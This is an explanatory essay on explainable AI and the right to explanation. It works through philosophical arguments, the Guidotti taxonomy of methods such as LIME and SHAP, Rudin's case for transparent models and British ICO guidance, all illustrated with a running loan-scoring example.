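Stated reasons can also be useful when they are not the true causes of a decision. Buijsman notes that other people can evaluate an explanation even if the person giving it doesn't fully understand her own motives. If the loan officer cites debts and the man has none, her refusal can't be upheld, whether or not his accent influenced her. A decision explained by software can be challenged in the same way only if the bank agrees to be bound by the reasons the software gives.

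### Does self-advocacy support a general right?

Cordasco and Véliz argue that informed self-advocacy can't by itself justify a general right to explanation. An explanation is useful for self-advocacy only if it is true and can be independently checked. But in some decisions, people work out the criteria only while considering the options. A theatre choosing a new artistic director, for instance, may discover what it wants by meeting someone unexpected. If it had to justify its choice by criteria that outsiders could verify, it might prefer a candidate with a tidy record to a better one. Cordasco and Véliz think a similar trade-off applies to AI systems. In their view, where people are owed detailed explanations, the duty to provide them rests on legality, fairness and trust rather than self-advocacy.

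This objection limits Vredenburgh's right to explanation more than it refutes it. The objection is much stronger for hiring an artistic director than for approving a loan, because a bank knows in advance that it wants borrowers to repay. Similarly, a welfare office has to apply criteria that a legislature has already chosen. Vredenburgh also applies the right only to institutions that people can't avoid, and she takes no position on whether most hiring decisions need an explanation.

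In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) also accept that explanations sometimes matter, but argue that a general right to them is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. The Australian case partly supports them, because publicity about a single method helped many people at once. The case is also an example of the outline explanation that Vredenburgh recommends, so the two sides may disagree less about what the government should have published than about whether each recipient had a right to it.

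### Five reasons to explain

Defenders of explicability often move between several justifications. It helps to distinguish them, because they call for different explanations and some are easier to satisfy by means other than explanation.

| Justification | Who needs the explanation, and when | What it should contain | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | A patient, before treatment | The options, their risks and what the software's ranking aims at | Very little, if the choice is hers |
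| Contestation | An applicant, after a refusal | The facts and rules used, and who can reconsider | A fresh decision by someone who gives reasons |
| Accountability | A court or regulator, after harm | What caused the harm and who was responsible for it | Liability without proof of fault, for compensation at least |
| Safety | Developers and professional users, before and during use | What the model relies on and when it fails | Trials and continued testing, in part |
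| Respect | The person affected, whatever the result | Honest reasons that she can understand | Nothing obvious |

The argument from consent is most persuasive in medicine, where patients can often refuse. Kim and Routledge have tried to extend it to explanations after the fact. They argue that when people agree to uses of their data that nobody can fully foresee, their consent is an incomplete transaction that depends on trust and implies a claim to a later explanation. This would cover a customer who gave a bank her data years before it bought a new model. But it offers little support to someone who had no real choice about handing over the data.

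London's argument mainly answers the case from safety, and it does so well when trials match the conditions of use. It does not address contestation, because even if a model is right 99 times in 100, the remaining person still needs to show that it was wrong about her. Robbins's demand that a professional be able to overrule the system combines safety with accountability. Vredenburgh's idea of self-advocacy includes contestation, the freedom to plan ahead and the chance to influence the rules.

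Respect is the hardest reason to test, because the other reasons usually apply as well. Imagine a patient whom a hospital has correctly ranked too low to receive a donor liver. She has no treatment to consent to, no mistake to correct and nobody to blame, and the ranking system is safe. If the hospital still owes her its reasons, as seems plausible, it owes them because the decision is about her life. Buijsman collects several arguments of this kind, including the view that a court should let defendants speak even when it could reach the right verdict without hearing them. Defenders of the four medical principles could treat this duty as part of respect for autonomy and deny that it needs a fifth principle, but a hospital can't fulfil the duty by making its ranking more accurate.

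## Sorting explanations by technical problem: the taxonomy of Guidotti and colleagues

In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018), Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues found that researchers didn't agree on what an explanation is. Some produced a set of rules, others a decision tree, and others a typical example. The survey therefore sorts methods by the problem they solve, with two main branches. In the first, engineers already have a black box and can explain the whole model, explain a single result or inspect how the model behaves. In the second, they build a transparent model from the start.

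### A lender with a simple formula

Suppose a lender scores loan applications as follows and approves any that reach 4 points:

score = 2 × monthly income in thousands of euros − 3 × missed payments + years at current address

An applicant earns 2,000 euros a month, has missed one payment and has lived at her address for two years. She scores 4 − 3 + 2 = 3, so the lender refuses her. The average applicant earns 2,500 euros, has 0.5 missed payments and three years at the address, and scores 6.5.

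Anyone who sees this formula can follow it. To try out the methods for black boxes, we can suppose that the lender rents the model from a supplier that keeps the formula secret, so the lender can only enter applications and read the answers. Real black boxes are usually far more complicated, but a simple one lets us check each explanation against the actual formula.

In the survey's notation, *b* is the black box. It turns an input *x* (here, three numbers) into an answer *b(x)* (approve or refuse). A readable stand-in, *c*, takes the same inputs. Its fidelity is the share of inputs on which the two agree:

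fidelity = number of inputs with c(x) = b(x) ÷ number of inputs tried

Accuracy has the same form but compares a model's answers with what really happened, such as whether borrowers repaid.

### Explaining the whole model

*Model explanation* means finding a readable model *c* that imitates the black box *b* on all inputs. The usual approach is to give the black box many real or invented cases, record its answers, and train *c* on those answers instead of on real outcomes. Trepan, a program from 1996, does this for neural networks and produces a decision tree, a chart of successive questions. Because the network can label any number of invented cases, Trepan has plenty of data for choosing even the questions near the bottom of the tree.

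Say the lender's engineers try 20 applications. They combine incomes of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 euros with zero or one missed payment and with one or three years at the address. From the answers they derive this tree:

- No missed payments: approve.
- A missed payment and an income of at least 2,500 euros: approve.
- A missed payment and a lower income: refuse.

The tree agrees with the black box on 18 of the 20 applications, a fidelity of 90 percent. The applicant would learn from it that people with a missed payment need a higher income, but it leaves out how long they have lived at their address. One of the two mismatches is a man with her income and her missed payment who has lived in the same place for three years. The tree predicts a rejection, but the lender approves him. So she wouldn't learn from the tree that she could get the loan by waiting a year.

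A bigger tree could include the address but would be harder to read. One research group in the survey trimmed its trees to between six and eleven levels for this reason. Researchers generally measure readability by size, such as the depth of a tree or the number of conditions in a rule. Guidotti and colleagues found no experiments on how long people take to understand an explanation.

### Explaining one refusal

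In *outcome explanation*, the interpretable model *c* has to match the black box *b* only near one input. A refused applicant usually wants this kind of explanation, but few methods provided it in 2018. The survey's summary table lists some fifty methods, of which 22 explain whole models and only seven explain single results. Five of those seven work only on deep neural networks that process images or text.

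LIME, the method from the husky experiment, was one of the two that could have handled a loan. It works in five steps:

1. Describe the case in parts that people understand, such as the words in a message or the patches of a picture.
2. Create many variants by removing some of the parts at random.
3. Run the black box on every variant.
4. Give each variant a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original case.
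5. Fit a weighted sum with only a few terms to the answers, and present its weights as the explanation.

Formally, LIME chooses the stand-in model that minimises the sum of its mismatch with the black box near *x* and its complexity.

In the loan example, LIME would slightly vary the applicant's three figures. If the supplier's system returned scores, the fitted weights would be 2, −3 and 1, the same as in the secret formula, because that formula is the same weighted sum for every applicant. If the system returned only "approve" or "refuse", LIME would have to fit a straight line to a sudden jump between the two answers, and the weights would depend on how far the variants lay from her case.

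Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem. When a model's behaviour changes sharply even close to the case being explained, there may be no faithful simple explanation, although LIME can estimate the mismatch and report it to the user. The choice of parts can also be unsuitable. For example, no selection of image patches will explain why a model labels sepia-toned pictures "retro".

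The other well-known method comes from game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use them to divide a model's output among its inputs and call the method SHAP. For the loan, the calculation starts from the average applicant's 6.5 points and replaces the average figures with the real ones:

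- Income: 2 × (2.0 − 2.5) = −1
- Missed payments: −3 × (1 − 0.5) = −1.5
- Years at address: 1 × (2 − 3) = −1

These attributions add up to −3.5 and bring the score down to exactly 3.

In a plain sum, the order of the replacements makes no difference. But suppose the lender took two more points off anyone with both a missed payment and less than three years at the address. Whichever of these facts came second would then trigger the deduction and seem responsible for all of it. The Shapley value averages over every possible order, so each fact takes half the blame, and the attributions become −1, −2.5 and −2. The general formula for input *i* is:

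φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, *S* is any set of inputs other than *i*, and v(S) is the expected score when only the inputs in *S* are known. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. With thirty inputs, there are more than half a billion such sets for each input, so software normally estimates the values from a sample. LIME's usual weights for its variants are rules of thumb and don't produce Shapley values, but Lundberg and Lee also worked out weights that make its fitted sum yield them.

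Much of the appeal of Shapley values comes from a theorem by Lundberg and Lee, who showed that they are the only way of dividing up a score that has three properties. The attributions add up to the model's output, a missing input gets nothing, and an input's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of inputs. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) restates the result with full proofs.

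The theorem applies only after someone has chosen a replacement for an unknown input. If the lender compares the applicant with a successful borrower who scores 7 points, because he also earns 2,000 euros but has no missed payments and three years at his address, her attributions become 0, −3 and −1, and income is no longer a reason for the refusal. Both this calculation and the earlier one are correct. A lender that preferred not to discuss income could choose the second comparison, so an applicant needs to know whom the lender compared her with. She also needs to know the pass mark, since neither set of attributions shows that she was one point short.

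### Inspecting how the model behaves

*Model inspection* produces a picture or description of the black box's behaviour rather than a model that stands in for it. In a sensitivity analysis, engineers change the inputs and record how much the output changes. A partial dependence plot shows how the average output across many people changes as one input varies.

For the lender, the average score at each income is 2 × income + 1.5. This reaches the pass mark of 4 at 1,250 euros a month, so an applicant who earns 2,000 might conclude that her income is fine. But with her missed payment and address, her score is 2 × income − 1, which reaches the pass mark only at 2,500 euros. Goldstein and colleagues developed individual curves to show the variation that is lost in an average. An auditor can start with the average to see how the lender treats people in general, but the applicant needs her own curve.

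Her curve also explains a single result, so the survey's categories overlap. Other inspection methods are of no use to her. Some show which units of a neural network activate for a given picture, which may help an engineer find a fault.

### Building a transparent model

With *transparent design*, engineers train a readable *c* directly on the data. The definition has no *b*, and fidelity is not an issue because the explanation is the model itself. Guidotti and colleagues list decision trees, rules and weighted sums as the forms that researchers generally accept as readable if they are small.

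If the lender published its formula, the applicant would see 4 − 3 + 2 = 3 and a pass mark of 4. She could check the three figures and work out that an income of 2,500 euros, a clean payment record or a third year at her address would each have been enough. A loan officer who knew that the missed payment was due to a fault at her bank could recalculate her score without it and get 6.

### Forms of explanation

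Several distinctions apply across the branches. A *global* explanation covers the whole model and a *local* one covers a single result. An explanation can be post-hoc or come from the model's own design. A method can be tied to one type of model or work on any. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) still use these distinctions to classify methods.

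A method may apply more widely than its label suggests. Trepan's inventors designed it for neural networks, but it uses only their outputs, not their internal workings, so it would work on any model that can be queried. A method that compares the individual trees in a large collection of decision trees, however, can't be transferred to a neural network. Methods that need only a model's outputs are valuable to outside investigators who can submit as many cases as they like. Guidotti and colleagues leave aside the harder situation in which investigators have only a fixed set of past decisions, as did the researchers who tried to reconstruct the COMPAS formula.

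The form of an explanation is a separate choice from the problem it solves. A tree, for example, can imitate a black box or replace it. For the refused applicant, the common forms would look like this:

| Form | What she might receive | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Missed payment, then income below 2,500 euros, then refusal | The effect of her address |
| Rule | The lender refuses everyone with a missed payment, at most 2,000 euros a month and at most two years at the address | How close she came |
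| Feature attribution | Income −1, missed payments −1.5, address −1, compared with the average applicant | The pass mark |
| Saliency map | A scan of her bank statement with the missed payment highlighted | What the model does with that line |
| Prototype | An earlier applicant with 2,100 euros, one missed payment and two years at the address, whom the lender also refused | Which of the similarities mattered |
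| Counterfactual | With 2,500 euros a month, or with no missed payments, she would have got the loan | The rest of the formula |

Everything in the table is true of the lender's model or of the tree that imitates it, but an applicant could act on only some of it. The counterfactual is the most practical explanation, and it has an advantage over the imitating tree because the lender can test it by entering the changed application into its own model.

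The 2018 survey has no category for counterfactuals. It includes a method that finds changes to a person's data that would turn a negative result into a positive one, but classifies it as model explanation even though the advice concerns individual cases. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) restates the original distinctions but groups the methods by data type. This helps in practice because a saliency map suits a scan better than it suits a row of three numbers.

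### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who worked on the COMPAS reconstruction, thinks that important decisions call for transparent models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that a stand-in with perfect fidelity would match the black box on every input, so people could use it instead. Any other stand-in is wrong on some inputs, and the reader can't tell which. The lender's tree was wrong about two of 20 applications, and neither applicant could have known.

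A stand-in can also match a model's predictions while relying on different factors. Rudin imagines a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal record and does not use race. Both factors are correlated with race in the data, so a stand-in could use race to reproduce most of the model's predictions, and the resulting explanation would be that a man will be arrested "because they are black". This would badly mislead a judge or defendant about the model. Rudin prefers to call such explanations "summaries of predictions".

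Saliency maps have a different weakness. Like the heat map of a medical scan, they show which parts of an image the network used but not how it used them. Rudin shows two saliency maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the evidence that it is a "Siberian husky" and one for the evidence that it is a "transverse flute", and they look almost identical.

The argument from fidelity is strong against stand-ins for whole models but weaker against counterfactuals, because anyone with access to the black box can check whether a counterfactual is true of it. Rudin objects that the most useful change differs from person to person. The applicant can't undo a missed payment, and she may find it easier to wait a year than to earn another 500 euros a month. The lender doesn't know which she would prefer, and she may misjudge it herself. A lender could reduce the problem by listing several changes,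 but she could work out all of them from the formula.

Rudin also argues that complicated systems cause ordinary mistakes. The COMPAS questionnaire is so long that if clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, more than half of all copies will contain an error. COMPAS also apparently doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, so judges are supposed to factor that in themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this, but they could see it at once if they had a published formula.

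As an alternative, Rudin offers a list of three rules that a program called CORELS learned from Florida records. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts none. On the Florida data, the list was about as accurate as COMPAS. CORELS searches for the list that minimises:

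share of wrong answers + λ × number of rules

With λ set at 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. The list is easy to read but not necessarily fair. Its first rule counts against young men for being men, though a defendant can see this and object to it.

Rudin's second example is a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO. According to Rudin, the organisers told entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it, but readable models predicted just as well. One of them, which Rudin had helped to build, won a prize. FICO described the task as combining accuracy with explainability and concluded that complex algorithms "can also be explainable", but if Rudin is right about the results, the task didn't require a complex algorithm.

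A general reason to expect such results is that a limited set of data usually leaves many different models almost equally accurate. Rudin calls this collection the *Rashomon set*. The larger it is, the more likely it is to contain a model that people can read, which is a reason to search for one even though it may not exist.

Rudin suggests two possible laws. The stricter would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. The milder would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The milder law looks easier to defend, because it would make companies try readable models without requiring a court to decide when two models are equally good. In an interview with AIhub, Rudin accepted black boxes for low-stakes uses such as advertising, and where a person can check the output afterwards.

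### The reply from accuracy

In 2017, Lundberg and Lee took the opposing view that, on large modern data sets, the most accurate models are often ones that even experts struggle to interpret. If this is true of loans, a lender that insists on a readable formula will turn away more people who would have repaid. Rudin replies that for tables of meaningful facts, the difference in accuracy is usually small, and that engineers can use what they learn from a readable model to correct the data. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 percent, while understanding the models and reprocessing the data improved it significantly.

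Recent comparisons support Rudin's view only if engineers choose the readable model carefully. *XNNTab* (2025) reports results for seven data sets on a scale where 1 is perfect. On one, logistic regression, a standard readable model based on a weighted sum, scored 0.701, while XGBoost, a popular black box, scored 0.716. On another, logistic regression scored 0.358 and XGBoost scored 0.974. A decision tree, which is also readable, scored 0.932 on that second data set, so logistic regression's low score was due to the weighted sum rather than to readability.

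*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 drug-research tasks in which readable models were less accurate than black boxes, but the gap was limited. It also cites a study of real policy settings that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and that supposedly interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain. The latter finding is evidence against the idea that choosing a decision tree or a weighted sum is enough to make a decision understandable.

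Finding a good readable model also takes work. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets. In tasks that sort cases into two classes, such as approving or refusing a loan, no method was consistently best, and the characteristics of a data set gave little guidance on which to choose. Methods that searched for especially compact models took much longer to train. The study compares these methods only with one another, so it can't show how much accuracy a lender would lose by choosing a readable model over an opaque one.

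The strongest competitors are now *tabular foundation models*, large neural networks that make predictions about a new table from labelled examples without further training. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) modified one so that each prediction combines past cases using visible weights. On 55 data sets, the modified versions came within 0.12 percentage points of a similar model without the visible weights. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, went further and made each person's prediction a weighted sum of that person's own features. Over 386 evaluations, their system was 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the foundation model it relied on, but it beat CatBoost, another strong black box, in 266 of them.

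With the best methods, transparent models now seem to lose about a percentage point of accuracy or less on loan data and similar tables. But the models these methods produce are transparent only in a loose sense. The system from Eisenberg and colleagues fits a new formula for every applicant, using past cases that a foundation model selects. An applicant could check that her own points add up, but she could not find out why missed payments count for more in her formula than in her neighbour's. Vredenburgh's right to explanation also calls for a single rule that the lender can publish, and this system has none. To provide one, a lender might reasonably accept a somewhat less accurate formula that is the same for everyone.

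The choice is harder with images. Rudin points to a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow, with parts of its training pictures. It was about as accurate as the black boxes it was based on. Its explanations are steps in its calculation, but it also learned its measure of similarity from data, so a user can see that it matched two throats without knowing what they had in common. These explanations are more informative than a saliency map but less informative than the lender's formula.

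### The TAILOR handbook

The Pisa classification also appears in guidance on the EU's ethical requirements. TAILOR, an EU-funded network of AI research centres, produced an online handbook of trustworthy AI for students, researchers and non-experts, with chapters based on the seven requirements of the EU expert group. The chapter on transparency begins with the group's three elements (traceability, explainability and communication) and then presents the tree from Guidotti and colleagues as a guide to opening black boxes. A developer who reads in the EU guidelines that people should be able to demand a suitable explanation can use the handbook to look up which technical problem that involves and which methods address it.

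This isn't independent support for the classification, because the chapter is partly adapted from the 2018 survey, and Fosca Giannotti co-wrote both the survey and the chapter's other source. The history in TAILOR's *Explainable AI* is also doubtful. It traces the field to the EU's data protection regulation, which took effect in 2018, but the survey lists a 1994 method for extracting rules from neural networks.

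The TAILOR handbook states that it emphasizes post-hoc explanations more than transparency, although the chapter also aims to encourage transparent models. This emphasis matters because the EU guidelines call for more than any branch of the taxonomy can provide, including records of the data. If the missed payment belonged to another customer with the same name, the decision tree, the attributions, the counterfactual and even the published formula would all correctly show that it counted against the applicant. To discover that the payment wasn't hers, she would need to know where the lender got the figure.

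## Sorting explanations by audience and purpose: British guidance and rival taxonomies

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, wrote the May 2020 guidance *Explaining decisions made with AI* with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The guidance sorts explanations into six kinds, based on what people want to find out. One kind includes telling a refused borrower where the lender got its figures. Guidotti and colleagues instead sorted explanations by the technical problem that engineers have to solve.

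The idea came from Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti's independent review of how to grow the British AI industry, published in October 2017. To encourage the use of AI, they recommended a framework for explaining its decisions. In April 2018 the government gave the job to the ICO and the Turing Institute. *Part 2* of their guidance describes it as good practice, not a statutory code.

### Six explanations of one refusal

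The chapter *What goes into an explanation?* describes the six types. A *rationale* explanation gives the reasons for a decision in plain language. A *responsibility* explanation identifies who developed the system, who manages it, and whom to ask for a human review. A *data* explanation covers the data used to make the decision and the data used to train the model. The other three describe what the organisation has done to avoid bias (*fairness*), make the system accurate and reliable (*safety and performance*), and anticipate its effects on people and society (*impact*).

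Each type includes an *outcome-based* explanation, which concerns one decision, and a *process-based* explanation, which shows that the organisation designed and ran the system responsibly. This resembles the distinction between local and global explanations, but a process-based explanation is mostly about the people who chose, tested and supervised the model, whereas a global explanation describes the model itself.

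Suppose the lender with the three-part formula is British and counts income in thousands of pounds. It refuses the same applicant, who is again one point short, and could write to her as follows:

| Type | About her refusal | About the system |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | "You scored 3 points and needed 4. Your income earned you 4 and your address 2, but a missed payment cost you 3." | "We chose a formula with only three parts so that our staff can explain every result." |
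| Responsibility | "If you want a person to reconsider, write to our lending review team, who will reply within a month." | "A supplier built the formula. Our head of lending approved it and is accountable for it." |
| Data | "Your income and address came from your form, and the missed payment from a credit agency's report of 3 March." | "The supplier set the points after studying 40,000 past loans." |
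| Fairness | "We would also have refused a man with the same figures." | "Every year we compare how often we refuse women and men, and people from different ethnic groups." |
| Safety and performance | "The system was working normally when it scored you." | "In tests on past loans, the formula was right about repayment 85 times in 100." |
| Impact | "You will not get this loan, but you can apply again. A third year at your address would give you 4 points." | "Before we introduced the formula, we studied how a refusal affects people who need money quickly." |

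If the missed payment belongs to somebody else, the data explanation is the one that could reveal the error. She could ask the agency for its report, find another woman's phone bill in it and send the lender a correction.

The sentence about a man with the same figures is true but almost useless. It follows the ICO's suggestion to make a comparison with a similar person of another gender or ethnicity, but the lender's formula uses neither, so changing them can't change the score. If recent immigrants move house more often than other people, the points for years at an address will still count against them as a group. The ICO warns about such hidden proxies in the same chapter, and only the yearly comparison of refusals would reveal this one.

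The types also overlap. The ICO discusses changes in behaviour that would lead to a better result under impact explanations, but it lists helping people change their behaviour as a purpose of rationale explanations. This makes no difference in a letter that includes both types, but a lender that left out impact explanations might cut the advice on how to get a better result, which is the most useful part of the letter.

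Some of the ICO's technical advice needs checking before use. As an example of how an organisation might measure accuracy, the ICO suggests maximising precision to reduce false negatives. Precision is the share of a model's positive results that are correct, so raising it reduces false positives and may well increase false negatives.

The ICO lists challenging a decision as a purpose of every explanation type except impact, and trust or reassurance as a purpose of four types: data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. These aims can conflict. Organisations are supposed to foster people's trust by "proving that they were not treated differently than others like them", which assumes that nobody was treated differently. If a lender's yearly comparison shows that it refuses one ethnic group twice as often as others with similar repayment records, the lender can't write a fairness explanation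 that is both honest and reassuring.

### Choosing what to tell people first

An organisation doesn't have to give everyone all six types of explanation. In *Task 1*, the ICO advises organisations to choose which to give before they design or buy a system, while they can still make sure the information will exist. They should start with rationale and responsibility, which most people will need, and then consider the sector and the possible harm. A hospital that uses AI to decide which critical care patients to treat first has far more to explain than a luxury shop that uses it to sort complaints.

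In one of the ICO's examples, an employer's software has learned from past data that people who went to all-male schools often reach well-paid executive posts. The software might therefore favour men, so applicants need a fairness explanation. In another example, a program that helps a radiologist find cancer might fail on an unfamiliar image, so the ICO recommends a safety and performance explanation. By the same reasoning, a lender should probably add a data explanation, since it relies on records that other companies keep.

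The remaining tasks, listed in *Summary of the tasks to undertake*, are to:

- prepare the data with explanations in mind
- choose a model that is interpretable enough for its use, or check that any supplementary explanation method is reliable
- translate the model's statistics into everyday reasons
- train the staff who will use the results
- decide how to present the explanation.

For the last of these, the ICO suggests layering the explanations, so that people see the priority ones first and can open the others if they want. This prevents "explanation fatigue" and can help a company protect its intellectual property and stop people gaming its system.

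The two chapters differ slightly on what belongs in the first layer. Rationale and responsibility are normally priorities, but in *Task 1* the ICO says an organisation may not wish to put them there. A lender could therefore open with its safety record and leave the missed payment behind a link. A woman who has never missed a payment would have no reason to think the link matters to her.

### The guidance after the 2025 Act

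The Data (Use and Access) Act became law on 19 June 2025, and the ICO marked the 2020 guidance as under review without withdrawing it. The Act rewrote the rules on automated decisions in the UK GDPR, the British version of the EU's data protection regulation. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. Since 5 February 2026, an organisation that makes a significant decision about someone solely by automated means has had to give them information about it and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

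Under the ICO's draft guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the first of these safeguards requires an organisation to explain how and why it reached its decision about a particular person, how the decision affects her and how she can challenge it. Repeating its general privacy notice isn't enough. A loan applicant, for example, might need to know which data the lender used, what period they covered and which risk factors the system identified.

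The regulator now regards parts of three explanation types from the 2020 guidance as a legal duty: the outcome-based side of rationale and impact, and the part of responsibility that tells people how to get a review. It recommends telling people whether another organisation's data influenced the result, which would help in the case of the wrongly recorded missed payment. The draft's list of what to tell people does not include fairness tests or error rates.

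The new safeguards also cover fewer decisions than the 2020 guidance, which includes decisions a person makes with the help of AI. If a loan officer properly considers the score before refusing an applicant, the applicant can't rely on the safeguards. They still apply if the human review is only a token sign-off, and organisations can misjudge whether the safeguards apply to them. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), in *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice*, reports ICO research on employers that use automated recruitment tools, which found that many were probably making solely automated decisions and that several did not know or did not acknowledge it.

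Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the UK's data protection regulator to write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, and courts will have to take the code into account. In *Our plan of action*, the ICO promised the code would cover transparency and explainability. Arnold & Porter do not expect it to take effect until 2027. A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026 with the same powers, according to *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (DCMS, 2026).

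Nobody seems to have scheduled a new version of the six types. *Technology*, the regulator's list of technology guidance in development, lists the final guidance on automated decisions for winter 2026 but has no entry for the guidance on explaining AI. Organisations can still use the 2020 advice, but they should check its statements about the law against the new articles.

### How a result arose and whether it is right

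The ICO describes the main aim of an explanation as "justifying a particular result" to the person it affects. This requires more than explaining how the result arose. The lender can explain the refusal by saying that the missed payment took 3 points off her score. To justify it, the lender would have to give reasons to think the refusal was right, for example that people who have missed a payment default more often, that 3 points is a fair measure of the difference, that the law allows lenders to consider missed payments, and that the missed payment was hers.

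Explaining a decision and justifying it can each be done without the other. A lender could accurately explain how its formula deducts points for foreign surnames, but nothing would justify the deduction. A loan officer could defend a refusal with excellent reasons that played no part in the decision.

The ICO thinks an organisation justifies a result by showing that it acted responsibly and by making its reasoning clear. This gives the applicant some evidence, but not proof, that the result is right. The lender may have run all its tests and still deduct as many points for a late phone bill as for a late mortgage payment. She could accept every sentence in the letter and still object that this is unreasonable, because the letter lacks Vredenburgh's normative explanation, which would defend the choice of 3 points.

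*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, describes four problems distinguished by the computer scientist Ed Felten. An algorithm may be secret, too complex for laypeople, unreasonable or unjust. In the first two cases, people can't find out how a result arose. In the last two, they may know exactly how and still want to know how the result is consistent with "a legal or moral code". Publishing or simplifying the formula would not answer someone who thinks the rule itself is wrong.

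### Causes, descriptions and permissions

*Modelling GDPR-Compliant Explanations for Trustworthy AI* (Sovrano, Vitali and Palmirani, 2021) distinguishes *causal* explanations of what led to a decision, *descriptive* explanations of the system and its data, and *justificatory* explanations of why the decision is good. Some justifications are *deontic*, meaning they appeal to permissions, obligations and prohibitions.

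They interpret the EU's data protection regulation to mean that people need descriptive explanations mostly before a decision, causal explanations mostly afterwards, and justifications at both stages. They observe that most research on explainable AI has been able to supply only causal explanations.

Their example is about Marco, a 14-year-old in Italy who uses WhatsApp. His father, Giulio, worries about Marco's privacy and wants to remove his account. Under the EU regulation, children younger than 16 generally need a parent's authorisation to consent to such services, but countries may set a lower age, and Italy has chosen 14. An automated system therefore rejects Giulio's request. The causal explanation is that the system applied the Italian rule instead of the general one and found that Marco was old enough. The deontic explanation is that the law allows Marco to consent for himself.

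These two are nearly the same because programmers wrote the legal rules into the system. With a learned model, they usually differ. The lender's 3-point deduction came from patterns in past loans, and no law or policy required the supplier to choose that number, so the lender has to justify it some other way. Even in Marco's case, the deontic explanation may not satisfy his father, Giulio, who could accept that the law permits the account and still doubt that having one is good for his son.

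Sovrano and colleagues also object to giving everybody the same explanation. A short one will leave out something that somebody needs, and a complete one could run to hundreds of pages. An AI that tailored explanations to each reader would be a further automated system in need of explanation. They propose to let readers build their own explanations step by step:

Eₜ₊₁ = p(D, Eₜ, iₜ)

Here *D* is everything there is to explain, including the data and the rules, *Eₜ* is the explanation so far, *iₜ* is what the reader does next, and *p* is the process that produces the next version. The refused applicant can stop whenever she is satisfied. She might begin with "3 points, 4 needed", select the missed payment and learn that it came from a credit agency, then select the agency's report and see an account number that isn't hers.

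This gives her more control than the ICO's layers, because the lender does not decide what she sees next. But it works best for people who already suspect a mistake. Someone who assumes the computer is right may stop at the first screen, so the lender's choice of starting point still matters a lot.

### What people ask for

In 2019 the computer scientist Tim Miller published a review of research from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things. He found that everyday explanations are *contrastive*, because people ask why one thing happened rather than another. They are also *selected*, because people give one or two causes out of many, and *social*, because speakers adapt them to what they think the listener already knows.

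The right answer can depend on the comparison the applicant has in mind. Suppose she asks why the lender refused her rather than a colleague who has the same income and one missed payment but has spent three years at his address. He scores 4, so the answer is her shorter time at her address. If she asks why the lender refused her now when it would have accepted her a year ago, the answer is the missed payment. Before it, she would have scored 5, even with one year less at the address. Both answers are true, but a lender that doesn't ask which comparison she means may give her the one she can't use.

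Mueller and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the study of conversation. Explaining something a listener already understands can suggest to her that she doesn't. A borrower who works in a bank might wonder what the lender means by telling her that missed payments count.

Miller's findings describe how people explain things and what satisfies them, so they can't settle what a lender should tell its customers. People often pick the most unusual or most convenient cause, and a lender that did the same could leave out an unlawful factor.

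Markus Langer and colleagues proposed a scheme in 2021 that starts from what different people want from explainable AI. They distinguish users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators, and list many things these groups want, including usability, safety, fairness and compliance with the law. In their model, a method supplies information, the information improves somebody's understanding, and better understanding helps satisfy the original want. A method can fail at any of these steps. The letter to the applicant might be accurate but too hard to understand, or she might understand it and have nobody to complain to.

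Langer and colleagues also distinguish between a system having a desirable property, such as fairness, and people being able to judge whether it does. If a loan applicant who wants fair treatment learns from an explanation that the lender discriminates, the explanation has succeeded even though she hasn't been treated fairly. A lender that rated its explanations by how fairly customers felt they were treated would count this one as a failure.

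### Where one counterfactual belongs

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) first separate models that people can understand directly from those that need a post-hoc technique. They then divide the techniques by type of explanation, such as simplifying the model or measuring the relevance of each feature. Although they define explainability relative to an audience, they do not classify methods by audience.

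Even a purely technical scheme of this kind can put similar methods in different categories. LIME falls under simplification and SHAP under feature relevance, although either would give the applicant a list of weighted factors.

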